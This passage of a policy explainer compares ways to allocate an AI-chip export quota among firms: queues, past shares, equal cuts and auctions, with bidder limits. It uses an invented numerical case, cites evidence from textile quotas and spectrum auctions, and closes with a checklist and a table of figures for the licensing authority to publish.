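Under *first come, first served*, A's chips are worth $240 million and B's $120 million, and nothing is left for the firms that value chips most. The total of $360 million is the lowest that any order of arrival could give. The best order, with A third and B last, gives $590 million, and the average over all 24 orders is $495 million. Even if A arrived last, it would get 10,000 chips worth $40 million, so it could gain up to $200 million by arriving early. Whatever it spends to arrive early reduces the total value.

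*Past shares* do slightly better, only because D has a small record.

With *equal cuts*, the authority grants two thirds of each honest request. Skully described this method as a form of lottery that gives the same expected result as a queue in random order. Here the two results differ slightly, at $500 million and $495 million, because the firms want different amounts. If A and B double their requests, the authority can grant only 40% of each request. That moves 13,333 chips from C and D to A and B and costs $56 million.

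In the *auction*, C and D get all the chips they want and A gets the remaining 50,000. A's bid sets the price at $4,000, so the government collects $400 million of the $590 million. With the other methods, the firms keep it all. But A could beat B by bidding just over $3,000, and then each firm would get the same number of chips while the government would collect only about $300 million.

All five allocations have a fill rate of 100%, so an official couldn't tell the best from the worst by that figure alone.

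### When a firm needs less than its share

Suppose A loses a large customer after the authority has set the past shares, and now needs only 45,000 chips. It still receives 60,000, so 15,000 go unused and the total value falls to $330 million. If A can transfer the spare chips to C, the total rises to $465 million. A has good reason to sell, since C would pay up to $9,000 for the right to a chip that A can't use.

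Trading could correct more than A's surplus. In the original case, C would buy 30,000 rights and D 10,000, while B sold all 30,000 of its rights and A sold 10,000. At $4,000 a right, A and B would collect $160 million from C and D. Each firm would end up with the same number of chips as under the auction, for a total of $590 million. Skully reached the same conclusion for farm quotas, assuming that firms can find each other and trade at no cost. That assumption is optimistic when every chip transfer needs a new licence.

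### When a firm bids to shut out rivals

Now suppose A bids $10,000 a chip, of which only $4,000 is what it would earn from the chip in a competitive market. The other $6,000 is what it expects to gain by keeping the chip from rivals. Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues (2011), in *Using Spectrum Auctions to Enhance Competition in Wireless Services*, give a formula for such a bid in auctions of radio frequencies. An established firm with M licences will pay up to

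(M + 1) × π₁ − M × π₂

for one more, where π₁ is its profit per licence if it keeps the rival out and π₂ its profit per licence if the rival enters. Suppose A already runs 120,000 chips in the country, twice as many as it is bidding for, so M is 2. If each chip earns $6,000 without new rivals and $4,000 with them, A will pay up to 3 × $6,000 − 2 × $4,000, or $10,000. The extra profit comes from charging customers more, so it makes sense to count A's chips at $4,000 when adding up their value to the market.

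A now wins 60,000 chips, C 30,000 and D 10,000, at $6,000 each. The value to the market falls to $570 million because 10,000 chips have moved from D to A. Revenue rises from $400 million to $600 million, so a finance ministry might call this the better auction. Cramton and colleagues advise regulators to worry less about revenue than about competition.

The example makes the auction look somewhat better than it should and is somewhat unfair to A. A pays $360 million for chips that earn it $240 million, so the bid makes sense only if keeping 10,000 chips from D is worth at least $120 million to A. C still gets everything it wants, but with a smaller quota the same bid would do far more damage. If the quota were 60,000 chips, A would take all of them, and the value would be $240 million instead of the $430 million that honest bids would give.

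A limit of 35,000 chips per bidder makes A's motive irrelevant to the result.

| | No limit | Limit of 35,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A bids $4,000 | $590 million, price $4,000 | $575 million, price $3,000 |
| A bids $10,000 | $570 million, price $6,000 | $575 million, price $3,000 |

With the limit, A gets 35,000 chips, C 30,000, D 20,000 and B 15,000, whichever bid A makes. The limit costs $15 million if A bids honestly and saves $5 million if A doesn't. On these figures alone, the limit is worth having only if A is more than 75% likely to bid against its rivals. But the figures leave out what customers gain from having four suppliers with new chips instead of three, which is the main reason for a limit. A limit of 50,000 would give $590 million in both cases, though an official would need to know the firms' values to choose it.

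The limit also weakens competition for the last chips. A, C and D can take only 85,000 between them, so B could offer $1 and still get the other 15,000. Under a uniform price, every firm would then pay $1, so the authority also needs a minimum price. Cramton and colleagues describe a related failure in Germany's 1999 spectrum auction, where a limit on each bidder let the established operators split the licences at low prices, and no new firm entered.

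They also discuss bidding credits, which are discounts for favoured bidders. With a 25% credit, D could bid $8,000 and pay $6,000, but it would still lose to A's $10,000. Setting a credit large enough to help D would require estimating how much A would pay to exclude rivals.

### Results that depend on the invented values

Some of these results follow from the methods themselves. A firm with no record gets nothing under past shares, however much it values chips. Equal cuts reward exaggeration unless everyone exaggerates equally. An auction with honest bids always gives the highest total value, because it fills the highest bids first. The size of its advantage and the ranking of the other methods depend on the invented values, especially on C valuing chips most. In the next table, the value of C's chips falls from $9,000 to $2,000 and nothing else changes.

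| Method | C values a chip at $9,000 | C values a chip at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, A and B first | $360 million | $360 million |
| Past shares | $390 million | $390 million |
| Equal cuts, honest requests | $500 million | $360 million |
| Equal cuts, A and B double | $444 million | $360 million |
| Auction, honest bids, no limit | $590 million | $420 million |
| Auction, limit of 35,000 | $575 million | $385 million |

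Past shares now beat both equal cuts and the auction with a limit. Equal cuts with honest requests are better than past shares only if C values a chip at more than $3,500. The lead of the auction without a limit over past shares shrinks from $200 million to $30 million, and the costs of running the auction and of any legal challenge could use that up.

The totals also depend on the assumption that every chip is equally useful. If C needs at least 25,000 chips to train its model, the 20,000 it gets from equal cuts are worth nothing to it, and the total falls from $500 million to $320 million, which is less than under past shares or the worst queue.

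Chinese textile exports offer some evidence on how often the firms without quota value it most. Until 2005 the Chinese government divided its quotas under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement among its firms, officially by past performance. *Trade Liberalization and Embedded Institutional Reform* (Khandelwal, Schott and Wei, 2013) compared sales of the same products in markets with and without quotas. Men's cotton pyjamas, for example, had a quota in the United States and Canada but not in the EU.

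When the quotas ended, the share of exports from firms already selling a product in a market fell by 12.2 percentage points relative to the change for exports that had not been under quota. The firms that replaced them were mostly private and charged lower prices than those that left, which suggests that the government had kept quota from more productive firms. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that an auction would have raised the industry's productivity by 15 percentage points, and that poor allocation accounted for 71% of the productivity lost to the quotas.

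This only partly supports the assumption about C. Firms that already exported other products gained 11.6 points of market share, while firms new to exporting gained 3.7. The loss of firms that stopped exporting offset part of these gains. In chips, the nearest equivalent to the first group is an established operator entering another country, rather than a start-up. State-owned firms, which were much less productive on average, also held a lot of the textile quota, so a chip authority without such favourites has less to gain from an auction. The 15-point estimate comes from a model, because the customs data did not include each exporter's productivity.

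Judging an allocation by what chips are worth to the bidders has another limit. *Quota Licenses for Imported Capital Equipment* (Spencer, 1996) models a country that restricts imported machines and also makes its own. If officials give non-transferable licences to only some firms, those firms use more machines than they would if they could sell their licences, and the firms left out buy local ones. Output of both machines and final goods rises. In a competitive market the country still does better with tradable licences, but the result can reverse if foreign sellers would otherwise take the quota rent, or if local machine makers' costs fall as their industry grows. The second condition might apply to China, which has its own chip makers, but not to most emerging markets. Spencer still did not recommend official allocation, because the model leaves out lobbying and the cost of the bureaucracy.

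### A checklist for the official

1. Decide whether the quota counts chips or TPP, and whether it limits a year's deliveries or the total installed.
2. Find out which buyers are exempt, as American firms largely are under the November 2026 rule. If A were exempt in the invented case, the other three firms would want only 90,000 chips and there would be nothing to ration.
3. Screen the remaining firms, trace each to its ultimate parent, and publish the names of those that pass.
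4. Ask each firm how many chips it can install in the period, with proof of power and space, and the smallest number it could use. If the total fits within the quota, grant every request and skip to step 9.
5. Estimate what a right is worth, and set deposits and any minimum price to match.
6. Choose the method. Use an auction if the law allows it and several unrelated firms will bid. Skully noted that a few competing bidders can be enough, but that licensing on demand may work better where trade is thin. If an auction isn't possible, cut requests equally within ceilings based on working electrical capacity. Keep past shares for cloud operators, for part of the quota and for a fixed time, and use a queue only when the quota is unlikely to fill.
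7. If nobody knows how bidders will behave, auction part of the quota first. From 2000, China let some firms bid for up to 30% of certain textile quotas.
8. Limit what each corporate group can hold, then check the limit against the requests. The eligible firms must be able to use the whole quota, and no single firm should be able to name its own price.
9. Write the rules on transfers, returns and unused quota before making the first award.
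10. Publish the quota, the rules and the dates at least 21 days before the quota opens, give firms at least 21 days to apply, and decide within 60 days of the deadline.
11. Give each refused firm the reason and a right of appeal, with a deadline short enough for the chips still to be worth having.
12. Before reducing the quota of a firm that didn't use it all, find out why.

Several of these steps come from the WTO's *Agreement on Import Licensing Procedures*, including the time limits, the right to reasons and an appeal, and the inquiry into unused licences. Under it, governments should also consider new importers and issue licences for quantities large enough to be economic. The agreement covers import licences, so it doesn't bind an office that licenses chip exports, but it shows that governments have accepted such deadlines for other goods. If security checks take months, as they did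 for Nvidia's H200 licences, the authority should finish them in step 3, before the 60 days begin.

### Figures to publish after the first year

| Figure | What it helps others judge |
|---|---|
| Chips requested, awarded, delivered and installed, by corporate group | Whether firms that went without could have used idle quota |
| Requests refused on security grounds, and requests cut for lack of quota | How much rationing took place |
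| Prices and quantities of all bids and transfers | Whether the chips went to firms that valued them most |
| Chips returned, reissued and left unused, with the reasons | Whether the rules on idle quota worked |
| Applications and awards for firms with no earlier quota | Whether newcomers had a real chance |
| Typical and longest waits for a decision | How much of a chip's useful life the process took |
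| Applicants' spending on lobbying, lawyers and consultants | How much rent-seeking the method caused |
| Computing time sold to customers in the country, excluding the operator's own group | Whether local users benefited |

Most of these figures are already in the authority's files or the operators' accounts. Lobbying figures are the hardest to collect, so the authority could require applicants to declare their spending and could audit a sample of the declarations.

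The authority should set the publication date in advance and list each firm's requests, awards and deliveries side by side. BIS's record of chip licences for China became public only because the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to release it, and that record did not confirm any deliveries. In the invented case where A's need falls, the authority's record would show that C asked for 30,000 chips and got none while 15,000 of A's went unused.

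The WTO agreement does not require governments to reveal information that would harm a firm's legitimate commercial interests. The authority can protect such information by publishing bids without names and waiting before it publishes each firm's quantities.

Quota prices can be used to estimate how much value a poor allocation loses. Baqaee and Sangani (2025) developed a way to calculate this loss from the relationship between quota prices and quota amounts, and applied it to cases including New York taxi permits and Chinese textile quotas. With a full list of bids, an outsider could estimate how much value the same firms would have produced if the quota had been allocated by past shares or equal cuts. The estimate would overstate the value produced by any firm that had bid to keep rivals out, so the list of bids should appear alongside each group's share of the computing power already in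 the country.
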